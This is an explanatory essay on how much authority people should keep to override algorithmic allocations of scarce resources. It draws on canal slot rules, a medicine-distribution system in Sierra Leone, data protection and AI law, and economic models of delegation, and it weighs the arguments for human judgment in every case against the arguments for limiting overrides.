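# Human Authority over Exceptions When Algorithms Allocate Scarce Resources

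## How algorithms allocate scarce capacity and where exceptions arise

An allocation algorithm uses data about competing claims to rank the claimants or divide a limited resource among them. Public agencies and companies use them to allocate canal transits, medicines, places on aircraft, shelter beds and donor organs. Some are formulas simple enough to work out by hand, and others rely on machine learning. In many of these systems, a person can still override the algorithm's result in a particular case. The people who build, run and study the systems disagree about how far that power should extend and who should hold it.

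An agency can ration scarce resources by ranking claimants, drawing lots or serving whoever comes first. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) contrasts algorithmic ranking with the other two methods. In its analysis, prioritising can itself create gaps between population groups, although weighting reduces the effect. But where some people's needs are far more acute than others', refusing to prioritise may be ethically or politically impossible, so agencies continue to rank claimants and the debate is about how they do it.

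### From data to a default allocation

In an invented example, a relief agency has 100 pallet places on an airlift. A city has asked for 100 pallets, each of which would serve 100 people. A remote valley has asked for 40, each of which would serve 60.

The agency starts with data on who is requesting supplies, how many pallets they want, and how many people each pallet would serve. Field staff may have counted some of these numbers and guessed others. Eligibility rules then determine which requests enter the calculation, for example only those from a recognised partner. The agency must also choose an objective, the quantity the algorithm maximises or minimises, which here is the number of people served.

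Weights determine how much one goal or group counts relative to another. Counting everyone equally, wherever they live, is also a weighting, though the agency may believe it has set none. Constraints are limits that apply whatever the objective, such as the aircraft's lifting power or a guaranteed minimum for the valley. The only constraint in this example is the limit of 100 places.

A city pallet serves 100 people and a valley pallet serves 60, so the algorithm gives every place on the airlift to the city. The airlift reaches 10,000 people, and the valley receives nothing. This is the default allocation, the one that takes effect if no person intervenes. An override occurs when a dispatcher replaces it in a particular case. An appeal is a claimant's request for someone to reconsider. On an airlift, an appeal that arrives after take-off can only affect the next flight.

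### Formulas, optimisers and predictions

The simplest allocation algorithms are points formulas. The Panama Canal Authority's *Panama Canal Transit Reservation System* (2026), the rulebook for booking passage through the canal, contains one for days when requests outnumber slots. It ranks shipping customers by their number of transits over twelve months and again by the tolls they paid, then averages the two ranks, weighting transits 40% and tolls 60%. A customer ranked second for transits and seventh for tolls would score 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.0. A customer ranked sixth for transits and third for tolls would score 4.2 and come out ahead, because lower scores win. Credits for cleaner ships can adjust the transit part. Anyone with the two ranks can check the result and see that the formula favors customers who already bring the canal a lot of business. The authority also auctions some slots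 and gives out certain leftover slots first come, first served.

A points formula scores each claimant separately. An optimiser searches for the whole plan that best meets the objective without breaking a constraint, so what one claimant gets can depend on what all the others have asked for. One such optimiser is SCOUT, a planning tool at the United Nations World Food Programme (WFP). According to WFP's *5 innovations transforming how WFP delivers food assistance*, it helps planners choose food suppliers, storage sites and delivery routes based on prices, transport costs and times, and limits on access. Planners in West and Central Africa and in Eastern and Southern Africa have the tool. By WFP's own figures, SCOUT saved US$6.2 million over 2024 and 2025 and cut emergency replanning from two weeks to one day. The savings figure doesn't show how any one country fared under the cheaper plan.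 Another WFP system, Optimus, uses mathematical models to plan the contents of food baskets as well as sourcing and delivery.

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past records and uses them to estimate an unknown number, such as next quarter's demand for a drug at a rural clinic. A formula, an optimiser or a person then uses the estimate to allocate resources. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Sierra Leone that does both. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, forecasts demand for each product at each health facility. An optimiser then divides the central stock to minimise expected unmet demand. In 2023 the government tried the system in five randomly selected districts out of 16, where it raised consumption of the allocated medicines by an estimated 19%.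 The government then extended it to the whole country.

When the trial began, the forecasts drew on at most 37 monthly observations for any product at any facility, and the records from poorer places had the worst gaps. For those places, the designers pulled the forecasts towards a simpler estimate based on the local population, so that clinics would not lose medicines because of bad paperwork. This statistical adjustment was also a decision about who gets medicines.

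### What an exception displaces

In the invented airlift, a request arrives for a generator that takes 5 places. The agency's data cover pallets and the people each one serves, but have no entry that fits a generator. If the dispatcher grants the request, 5 city pallets, which together hold supplies for 500 people, come off the aircraft.

That loss, called displacement, is what other claimants give up when someone grants an exception from a fixed stock. It may be a delay, as when the pallets fly tomorrow instead, or it may be final. In both cases, the people who lose are less visible than those who benefit. Someone calls about the generator, but the 500 people who would have received the last five pallets may never learn that they were in the plan.

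US military airlift has a formal procedure for requesting exceptions, which does not involve AI. Under the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI24-602V2* (2023), a "Green Sheet" lets a specific shipment move ahead of other priority cargo from the same military service. Only the office that clears cargo for military flights may order one. A colonel or equivalent must sign the request, "urgently required" does not count as a reason, and nobody may ask for blanket treatment. Cargo under a "Purple Sheet", which needs approval from the logistics staff of a combatant command, moves ahead even of Green Sheet cargo. A Green Sheet request must give the shipment's size, its route and the reason for the hurry, but the list of required contents does not include the cargo that will be delayed.

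Some exceptions use capacity outside the regular allocation. The Panama Canal Authority can assign a transit to a warship or other government vessel that failed to get a slot through the regular process. This transit is added to the slots regularly offered, so no ship with a reservation loses its place. Ships without reservations presumably wait longer, since the locks can handle only a limited number of vessels a day.

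### Four reasons for an exception

Perhaps the generator would run the pumps at the city's waterworks. The agency's goal is sound and its arithmetic is correct, but its calculation lacks this fact. The five places would otherwise serve 500 people, so by the agency's own standard the generator should fly if it serves more than 500. Gaps like this can be systematic. Chung and colleagues explain that records in Sierra Leone include patients who receive medicine but not those turned away because a clinic has run out, so the data understate demand where medicine ran short.

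A wrong prediction is different because the algorithm has a number, but the number is false. Suppose 1,500 people have left the city since the survey, and the last 30 city pallets would serve only 50 people each. The default allocation now reaches 8,500 people. Giving those 30 places to the valley would reach 8,800, so an official who knows about the departures can improve the result without questioning the goal. Before the new system arrived, district pharmacists in Sierra Leone made large manual changes to the allocations from an earlier spreadsheet because its estimates did not seem to match what their facilities needed. It is hard to tell whether the changes helped, because officials estimated that unfilled facility requests averaged about 42% in that period, and that figure already includes the manual corrections.

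An unforeseen situation arises when conditions change after an agency has made its plan, even if the data and forecast were sound at the time. Suppose a bridge reopens overnight and lorries can bring 40 pallets to the city by morning, while the valley still has no other route. Flying 60 pallets to the city and 40 to the valley would now serve 12,400 people in all, but the algorithm does not account for deliveries by lorry. The Panama Canal faced a large unforeseen situation in August 2026, when the El Niño climate pattern cut rainfall over its reservoirs. Under *Advisory to Shipping No. A-28-2026* (2026), the Panama Canal Authority gave priority to container ships with the greatest capacity in the competition for slots in the canal's newer, larger locks, and used the customer ranking only to break ties. The authority also froze the ranking.

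The situation was only partly unforeseen. The canal had taken similar measures in late 2023, and its July 2026 rules already had a table of reduced slot numbers with a row for water conservation. The August advisory suspended the table. Soon afterwards the Panama Canal Authority (2026) revised the scheme for the larger locks, citing customer feedback. From 30 August it lifted the limit of one slot per customer per day and set minimum allocations for each main market segment, with at least five slots a day for container ships. These changes went beyond overrides because they set new rules for everyone. Officials had many cases of the same kind, which gave them good reason to change the constraints and priorities instead of granting exceptions ship by ship.

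The last reason is disagreement with the goal itself. A dispatcher may accept every number in the plan and still think it wrong to leave the valley with nothing. Each place that goes to the valley instead of the city lowers the total by 40 people, and better data will not change that. Goals that sound harmless can also produce very bad plans. Chung and colleagues point out that an optimiser set to minimise the number of facilities that run out of stock could do so by sending nothing to a few of the busiest ones and keeping all the rest full. An official who corrected that plan one facility at a time would be using individual exceptions to fix a flaw in the goal.

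In practice the four reasons are hard to tell apart. Calculating the generator's break-even figure of 500 means counting a person with running water the same as a person with a food parcel, which is a judgement about the goal. A dispatcher who dislikes the goal can also present the objection as a missing fact, because that is easier to get approved. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Missing facts need a new field in the data, and bad forecasts need a better model. A sudden change needs someone with the power to act at once, and a disputed goal needs a decision from whoever is entitled to set it.

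### Where people can hold authority

Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution instead of simply enlarging or shrinking it. Discretion here means the authority to choose among permitted outcomes by one's own judgment. Their argument is mainly conceptual, but the Sierra Leone case fits it. Previously, the national agency divided medicines among districts, and district pharmacists divided them among facilities. The new system proposes an amount for every facility. The pharmacists can still change these amounts, but they now start from the system's proposal.

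People can first exercise authority when they choose the algorithm's goals, weights and constraints. Whoever gave tolls a 60% weight in the Panama Canal's ranking affected every later competition that used it, without reviewing any individual ship. In the airlift, someone could guarantee the valley a minimum number of places at this stage.

The next step is approval of the finished plan. In Sierra Leone, agency managers and district pharmaceutical managers reviewed the output before it became final. How much reviewers can catch depends on the size of the plan. A plan for 100 pallets fits on one page, but the Sierra Leone evaluation covered 36 products and roughly 1,060 facilities, which means up to 38,000 separate amounts to review.

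In another design, known as deferral, a person decides only the cases that the system flags. The generator is easy to flag because its entry for people served is blank, but the city's outdated population figure is hard to flag because it looks like any other number. How well deferral works therefore depends heavily on the rule for passing cases to people.

Sierra Leone's planners have a broader power to override any case, flagged or not, but used it sparingly. On a scale where 1 means that the actual and proposed allocations were identical, the overlap ranged from 0.89 to 1. That could mean either that the proposals were good or that the planners did not check them closely. The canal's rules are stricter. They cap the number of large ships that may book passage through the older locks in each direction, and only the Vice President for Operations or a designee may authorise an exception to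 those caps, provided that it does not compromise efficiency.

Appeals differ from all of these because the claimant starts them. The canal has a limited process similar to an appeal. Customers have 30 days after a ship's visit to request a correction if the transit was credited to the wrong customer's account. A correction improves the customer's future ranking but does not restore a slot the customer has already lost.

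An agency can combine these powers in many ways, and people hold four views on the right mix. Some want a person to decide every case, with advice from the algorithm. Others want officials to follow the algorithm and limit overrides. A third group would leave people only selected exceptions, and a fourth cares most about political control of goals and priorities. These groups disagree about whether human overrides improve the allocation, who receives the exceptions, whether human sign-off provides real review and accountability, and whether anyone can present the trade-offs to political decision-makers in a form they can use.

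## The case for a person deciding every case

Supporters of this view accept that an algorithm may rank claimants, forecast needs and recommend an allocation, but they insist that a person must then make each decision and answer for it. They claim that an agency owes each claimant something that a good average result does not provide, and they can hold this view without believing that people make fewer mistakes than algorithms. The main arguments come from legal philosophy, American law on fair procedure, and studies of officials who deal with the public. These arguments imply different duties for the person deciding, and none quite shows that a person must decide every case.

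### Individual justice

Suppose a shelter has one bed left, and two women have the same score on its intake form, which has no question about abuse. Both answered yes when asked if they had somewhere to sleep tonight, but one would sleep at her sister's and the other would go back to a man who beats her.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, calls the principle at stake individual justice. Under this principle, anyone judging a person should look at that person's own qualities and circumstances, not at generalisations about people who resemble them. Binns traces the idea to Aristotle, who thought that general pronouncements about human behaviour sometimes go wrong. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

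The argument has two premises. The first is that people differ in ways that matter to a decision and that nobody can list in advance. The second is that an algorithm works from a list of features, so it gives the same result to any two people who share them. If both hold, the algorithm only decides about types of person. More data makes the types narrower but doesn't remove them. A new question about violence would separate the two women, but it would group the second with everyone else who ticked the new box. Binns applies the point even to models built for "individual fairness", a technical standard under which similar people should get similar outcomes, because someone still has to define similarity, and everyone who counts as identical under that definition gets the same treatment.

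The caseworker must therefore look beyond the form for information that the algorithm did not have, and be open to kinds of reasons that its designers did not consider. She needs time, a conversation with the claimant and the power to act on what she learns. Binns writes only that a human in the loop "may be able to" serve individual justice.

The second premise is weaker now that a language model can read a caseworker's notes or a claimant's letter and identify the violent man without a question about him on the form. That leaves the moral claim that a person should be the one to weigh such a fact. Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend a claim of this kind, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be, and that relying heavily on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. They also concede that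 people often do badly when they review an algorithm's output.

Individual justice is also harder to apply when resources are scarce. In its pure form, it requires the decision-maker to judge each case on its own, setting aside what earlier, similar cases suggest. That makes sense in a criminal trial, where acquitting one defendant takes nothing from the next. But the shelter has one bed, so the caseworker has to compare the two women on some common scale. For scarce resources, the argument supports hearing each claimant properly before comparing them, but not avoiding the comparison.

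### Due process

The second argument is about people's ability to understand and contest a decision. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) starts from the American constitutional rule that a government must give someone notice of its reasons and an opportunity to be heard if it takes away their liberty or property. She worries that automated systems can formally provide both while making them useless.

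One of Citron's examples is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which helped to decide who received food stamps. Under federal law, people could count as homeless if they were staying temporarily in someone else's home for no more than 90 days. She imagines a woman staying with her sister. A worker enters the woman's details, the system does not classify her as homeless, and the worker accepts the result. The woman cannot find out why. The worker may have misdescribed her stay, or the programmers may have coded the homelessness rule wrongly. The system also asked whether claimants were "beggars", which neither federal nor state policy required, and her answer may have counted against her. Coding errors were a real risk, because the programmers had changed more than 900 rules in translating policy into software.

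If the woman asks for a hearing, the official may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Citron therefore wants safeguards in addition to a human official. Systems should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step. Hearing officers should be trained in how such systems fail, and should explain in detail which computer-generated findings they relied on.

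All this costs money, and American courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against the interest at stake and the errors it would prevent. Citron argues that they miscalculate when the procedure concerns software. Suppose an expert charges $50,000 to find a coding error that costs each of 5,000 claimants $100. The expense looks absurd for one claimant, but the agency only has to fix the code once, and the correction is worth $500,000 across all 5,000. By contrast, a school that gave suspended pupils full hearings would have to pay for a new one at every suspension.

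Citron does not ask for a person to decide every case. She prefers well-made automation where consistency matters more than discretion, and where human bias is a greater danger than automation bias. She would not automate decisions that depend on open-ended standards, or policies that let people plead extenuating circumstances. When a law provides that an official "may" do something, she takes this as a sign that a person should decide.

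Her argument needs some adjustment for scarce resources. Food stamps go to everyone who qualifies, so correcting one woman's claim takes nothing from anyone else. American courts also tie due process to a legal entitlement, which someone waiting for a discretionary place often lacks. The case for giving reasons applies easily to a shelter bed or a housing list, but the legal right to due process may not.

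### Judgment where public goals conflict

The political scientist Michael Lipsky, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. He found that their agencies had vague or conflicting goals and never enough resources. A welfare office, for example, has to help each client, discourage dependence and get through the day's caseload. Legislators rarely settle how much of one goal to give up for another, so the worker handling the case has to decide. In Lipsky's account, the choices and routines of these workers effectively become the policy.

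Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist, expanded this argument for judgment in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), drawing partly on his work as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency. Zacka holds that frontline officials must be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful all at once. Spending ten more minutes with a distressed man may be responsive, but everyone behind him waits longer. If no fixed ranking of these values is right in every case, nobody can write the correct weights into a formula beforehand, and someone has to weigh them after seeing the case.

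Deciding every case is demanding work for officials. Zacka describes how pressure can narrow their approach, so that some become indifferent processors of files, others enforcers who look for cheats, and others carers who give everything to the client in front of them. Good judgment means keeping all the values in view, which depends on manageable caseloads and on colleagues who will challenge a one-sided habit. Lipsky also saw problems with discretion. The overworked officials he described rationed help through queues and inconvenience, and gave more attention to clients who seemed likely to succeed.

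This argument is against fixing the exchange rate between goals in advance, which an allocation algorithm must do. Its weak point is that a caseworker uses an exchange rate too, usually without stating it. In the airlift example, a dispatcher who gives some of the city's places to the valley has decided that reaching the valley is worth a lower total. That decision may be defensible, but it is hard to see why whoever is on shift should make it.

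### What the law guarantees

German law comes close to Citron's line between rules and discretion. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and there is, in translation, "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is an official's room to judge how an open-ended legal term applies. So if a law leaves an official free to award or refuse a grant, a person must decide. The section guarantees a human decision only in discretionary cases, and the official may still take advice from software.

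The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal systems into four levels by impact. In its 2023 text, systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, where the effects are permanent or hard to reverse, "the final decision must be made by a human". The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, but the key changes listed in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* concern transparency, senior accountability, testing and consistency with other policies, not who makes the final decision. The directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains, so agencies cannot avoid it by having an officer sign at the end.

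The best-known provision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives individuals a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It does not guarantee human involvement in every such decision, because it has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and automation authorised by legislation. Under the first two exceptions, the individual can still request human intervention, express a view and contest the result, so human review happens only on request. Authorising legislation must contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 also protects only natural persons, so a shipping line that loses a canal slot cannot use it.

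Much depends on what counts as human involvement. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority issued guidance that requires assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Individual justice requires almost the same of the caseworker.

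The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations have more freedom to make such decisions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must provide safeguards, which the law firm Stevens & Bolton lists as transparency, a way to request human intervention and a chance to contest the outcome. The firm's note on the draft official guidance adds that rubber-stamping a recommendation does not count as meaningful involvement. For most decisions, British law now guarantees human review after the fact. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, notes that many decisions outside Article 22 will also be subject to human review under wider data protection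 law or other rules for public bodies.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services. Under Article 14, designers must make it possible for a human overseer to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". Neither article requires a person to decide each case. The Act comes closest to that for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU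 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) finds that both EU laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on the overseers' place in an organisation's governance. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises matching the strength of oversight to the risk and accepts lighter arrangements for low-risk uses.

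English administrative law has a much older rule, not specific to machines, that a public body with discretion may adopt a policy but may not "fetter" its discretion by refusing to consider exceptions. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The ministry gave investment grants but refused them for items costing less than £25, and the company had spent some £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted that a large authority could develop a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided it was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The company lost because the ministry had listened, and the law guarantees only willingness to consider an exception. By the same logic, a council with discretion over housing could use a scoring algorithm for every applicant, but it could not treat the score as final when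 someone raised a new circumstance.

Dutch law goes further and gives officials explicit power to depart from a rule. Under Article 4:84 of the General Administrative Law Act, an authority must follow its own policy rules unless special circumstances would make the consequences disproportionate to the rule's purpose. Many statutes and local ordinances also contain a hardship clause, or *hardheidsclausule*, which lets an authority depart from the legislation itself. Municipal housing ordinances commonly let the mayor and aldermen deviate in the applicant's favour where the ordinary rule would cause particular hardship. These clauses don't guarantee that a person decides each case or that a plea succeeds, but they give an official who is persuaded the power to act. A right to human review may not do that if the reviewer must apply the same rule. However, the usual housing clause refers only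 to the applicant and doesn't mention the household that would otherwise have had the home.

### Huq's objection and a reply

The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) rejects a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision*, where he takes on the most sympathetic case he can find. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. One conscientious official looked into the result and found the error. Her case makes it seem obvious that everyone should have access to such an official.

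Huq answers that a policy of human review must be judged by all the cases it affects. A hypothetical agency has refused 1,000 applicants, 900 correctly and 100 by mistake, and all of them appeal. The reviewers approve 60 of the 100 who were refused by mistake, but also 90 of the 900 who were refused correctly. The agency's errors rise from 100 to 130, because 40 mistaken refusals remain and the reviewers have added 90 mistaken approvals. If the agency allocates a fixed number of homes, it must also find 150 for the successful appellants. Huq makes this last point about welfare, where a benefit given to an undeserving person could have gone to a needy one.

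Letting only borderline applicants appeal does not satisfy Huq. People with money or know-how may be more likely to appeal whether or not they have a good case, and reviewers have no easy way to tell true stories from false ones. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved. Huq also points to American federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply, and almost doubled in some places, after the Supreme Court freed judges from binding guidelines in 2005. Sentencing does not divide up a fixed supply, so this is evidence about inconsistency and not about whether an exception for one person takes a resource from another.

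Huq also rejects the claim that human attention is always more respectful. A claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger go through her failings, and may prefer an impersonal process. If the law has already fixed which facts count, a new fact will not help her. If the system lacks an important fact, Huq would rather improve the data for everyone than correct cases one at a time. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, with protections for due process, privacy and equality. Green (2021) objects on different grounds in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubting that people can do the supervising such policies expect of them.

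Huq's argument is strong against the claim that adding a person reliably improves accuracy. It is weaker against the argument from conflicting goals, because Huq agrees that machines should not make morally charged judgments. Lipsky and Zacka would reply that allocating scarce help involves many such judgments.

The arguments from individual justice and due process can also survive in a more modest form. Taylor could accept that the system was right 99% of the time and still want to know whether it was wrong about her, which she can't learn from the error rate. She needs a reply that addresses her circumstances, gives reasons, and comes from someone with the power to change the result. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers one way to decide when a data-driven rule has treated a person properly, based on how individualised the rule is, how uncertain it is, and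 how much harm the decision could do. A rough rule may be acceptable for allocating warehouse space, but a refusal that could leave someone in danger tonight needs much closer scrutiny.

This reply gives up some of the original view. A reasoned answer requires a person who can be reached and can depart from the algorithm, much as *British Oxygen* requires a body that will listen, but it does not require anyone to decide undisputed cases. It also creates a second obligation when the stock is fixed, because if the caseworker gives the last bed to the woman in danger, the woman who came second can fairly ask for reasons too.

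## The case for following the algorithm and limiting overrides

The woman who came second for the last shelter bed has reason to want caseworkers to have less freedom. Her caseworker used judgment, and she might have got the bed on another shift. Supporters of narrow discretion start from that worry. They want officials to follow the algorithm's allocation in nearly every case and depart from it only on limited, recorded grounds, perhaps with a senior signature like the one a Green Sheet needs. They can accept that the algorithm makes mistakes and that some overrides are plainly right, but they argue that permission to override allows bad overrides as well as good ones.

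### Consistency, pressure and repair

The main argument for limiting overrides comes from *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Noise is unwanted variation in decisions, as when two officials decide the same case differently. It differs from bias, which is error in one direction, as when an official is harder on one ethnic group. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise* cites a judge's mood and the weather as things that affect outcomes but shouldn't. Noise doesn't cancel out when resources are scarce. If one caseworker houses a man with modest needs and another turns away a woman in danger, the average may look reasonable, but the shelter has made two mistakes.

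Coglianese and Lai point out in *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022) that the results of American disability claims differ markedly from one official to another. A single national algorithm could make them more uniform. But the cases it treats alike may be alike only in the recorded data, as with the two women who had the same intake score.

Narrow discretion also protects officials from pressure. A dispatcher with no power to add cargo can't be bullied or bribed into adding it. Coglianese and Lai argue that an algorithm pursues whatever objective its operators set and poses no risk of corruption itself, provided that the operators act responsibly and answer to the public. That condition is important, because anyone who can influence the algorithm's weights can favour a group in every later allocation. But an auditor can find the weights in one place, which is easier than tracing small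 favours across hundreds of files. Scattered favours are also a concern when staff place donor organs outside the ranked order.

Central control makes errors easier to measure and correct. A machine-learning system needs a mathematically precise goal, so an agency can compare the system's results with that goal. If the agency finds a fault, it can fix the code once, as in Citron's example. Coglianese and Lai point out that the alternative is to retrain many officials.

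*Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) argues that algorithms should be compared with the decisions people actually make. It describes human decision-making as an algorithm too, one that suffers from fatigue, prejudice and groupthink. On this view, an 8% error rate doesn't count against a system until someone has measured the officials' error rate. Public preference doesn't settle the matter either. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes how people prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them.

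Solove and Matsumi call this the "Awful Human Argument" and think it far too optimistic. It also leaves out the option of using the algorithm and letting officials override it occasionally. That combination may do better than the algorithm alone, even if the algorithm does better than officials working alone. To justify limits on overrides, supporters need to test whether overrides improve the algorithm's decisions.

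### When an override pays

Suppose a correct override gains *g*, a wrong one loses *l*, and a share *p* of overrides are correct. The average result of an override is then *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. This is positive only when

*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

Suppose a correct override gains 10 (*g*) and a wrong one loses 5 (*l*). The break-even share is then 5/15, so overrides improve the allocation if officials are right more than a third of the time. If a wrong override loses 40 instead, they must be right more than 80% of the time.

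In Huq's hypothetical agency, reviewers reversed 150 refusals, of which 60 were mistaken, so 40% of their overrides were correct. Huq counted mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals equally, so more than half of the overrides had to be correct to improve on the algorithm's decisions. But if correcting a mistaken refusal gains 10 and a mistaken approval loses 5, the same overrides gain 600 and lose 450, for a net gain of 150. The case for limiting overrides therefore depends partly on how bad each kind of error is, which is a value judgment.

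When the stock is fixed, both *g* and *l* must account for the supplies that an override displaces. The generator in the airlift example takes the place of supplies for 500 people. Suppose it would bring water to 900 people if the waterworks needs it and to nobody if the waterworks doesn't. A correct override then helps 400 more people and a wrong one helps 500 fewer, so the dispatcher should be more than 56% sure before granting the request. If she forgets the displaced pallets, she sees a possible gain of 900 and no possible loss, and even a tiny chance that the waterworks needs the generator seems enough to justify sending it. Officials who hear only from the person asking will tend to override too often.

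Private information raises the share of correct overrides. A dispatcher who has phoned the waterworks can tell a real emergency from a precaution. Noise and bias lower the share by leading officials to reverse correct decisions. Huq's reviewers reversed 60% of the mistaken refusals and 10% of the correct ones. If a noisier group reversed the same share of mistaken refusals but 20% of the correct ones, only 60 of its 240 overrides (25%) would be right, which is below the one-third threshold.

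A better algorithm has a similar effect. If only 50 of the 1,000 refusals were mistaken, the original reviewers would reverse 30 of those and 95 correct ones. The share of their overrides that were correct would fall to 24%, even though they were no worse at their jobs. An agency that improves its algorithm may therefore need to tighten its override rules.

Research on human discretion is mixed. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) found that a model of New York judges' own bail decisions outperformed the judges, which suggests that their departures from their usual pattern were mostly noise. Bail decisions don't allocate a fixed supply, and the judges weren't overriding an algorithm, so for overrides in allocation the finding is only a warning that people may use unrecorded information poorly. Kleinberg and colleagues expected such tools to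 advise judges, not replace them.

*Beyond Automation* (Pokharel, 2025) summarises evidence from homelessness services in St. Louis, where housing is scarce. Caseworkers systematically departed from simple rules, often for households they considered less vulnerable, and their departures brought greater benefits than random ones. This is good evidence that they had private information. But outperforming random departures from a simple rule is easier than outperforming a well-built algorithm, and it doesn't show whether the caseworkers were above or below the break-even line.

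### What officials stop finding out

The break-even condition takes officials' knowledge as given, but officials have to gather that knowledge, and they may stop if it doesn't affect any decision. Aghion and Tirole modelled this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about a proposal will often approve it, which leaves real authority with the subordinate. The same can happen with software. A manager who signs off 38,000 drug allocations has formal authority, but much of the real authority lies with whoever designed the system.

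In the model, a superior and a subordinate each spend effort learning which plan they prefer. Suppose the superior is headquarters, the subordinate is a dispatcher, and headquarters has a 50% chance of learning its preference whatever the dispatcher does. The dispatcher gets a benefit *b* if his preferred plan goes ahead and half of that if headquarters' preferred plan does. If headquarters has the final say, the dispatcher's knowledge matters only when headquarters is uninformed, so it is worth 0.5*b* to him. If the dispatcher has the final say, he can always use what he learns and get *b*. If he learned nothing, he would follow headquarters' suggestion when there was one and get 0.25*b* on average. His knowledge is then worth 0.75*b*, so formal authority gives him a stronger reason to investigate.

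Suppose this raises the dispatcher's chance of being informed from 40% to 60%, and that headquarters values its own favourite plan at 100. If it values the dispatcher's favourite at 90, delegation raises its expected result from 68 to 74. If it values his favourite at only 50, delegation lowers the result from 60 to 50. Because headquarters gives up control in exchange for better information, delegation helps only when the two sides want similar things.

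A strict rule against overrides weakens the dispatcher's incentive to gather information even further than central authority does in this model, where an uninformed headquarters still accepts his proposal. If the algorithm's plan stands whatever he learns, he has no reason to phone the waterworks, and the agency also loses facts that could have improved the algorithm. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies the theory to AI. In its model, an AI's choices may be closer than a person's to what the organisation wants, but giving a person authority motivates them to learn. If that person's effort is valuable enough, the organisation may do better to leave the decision with them, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

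Supporters of narrow discretion can draw a good reply from the same theory. Aghion and Tirole expect organisations to centralise decisions that affect other divisions, and an exception from a fixed stock leaves less for everyone else. A dispatcher can see what the waterworks needs, but meeting that need may leave another district short. Aghion and Tirole also expect a well-informed superior to keep authority. An agency with good data on every district has less to gain from its dispatchers' initiative than an agency without it.

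Supporters might therefore ask officials to report what they learn without letting them decide. This helps only if officials report honestly. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's will withhold information, because a better-informed superior overrules him more often. By the same logic, a caseworker who expects that a truthful answer would keep her client from getting a bed may leave the question blank.

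### Wrong for everyone at once

The hardest objection to limiting overrides is that a consistent algorithm repeats the same mistake everywhere it is used. If it treats anyone with somewhere to sleep tonight as safe, it will pass over every woman who would be going back to a violent man, at every shelter that uses it. Caseworkers also misjudge risk and fail some people, but their mistakes differ, so someone whom one caseworker refuses may do better with another.

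Such errors can come from the data or from a change in conditions. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, is broadly optimistic about algorithms but warns that their inputs, or the outcomes they predict, may reflect past discrimination. Coglianese and Lai describe algorithms as "brittle" when conditions change faster than anyone can retrain them, as when a pandemic upsets an economic forecast built in stable times. Strict compliance can also hide signs of error. When Sierra Leone's district pharmacists made large changes to the old spreadsheet's allocations, they at least showed that its estimates might be wrong.

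Defenders answer that officials can be consistently wrong too. If most caseworkers share a prejudice, a claimant gains little by switching to another, and nobody can remove the prejudice by editing code. Coglianese and Lai note that human judgment can also become brittle in unusual circumstances. A systematic error in an algorithm at least leaves a pattern that an auditor can look for, and the agency can then correct the error.

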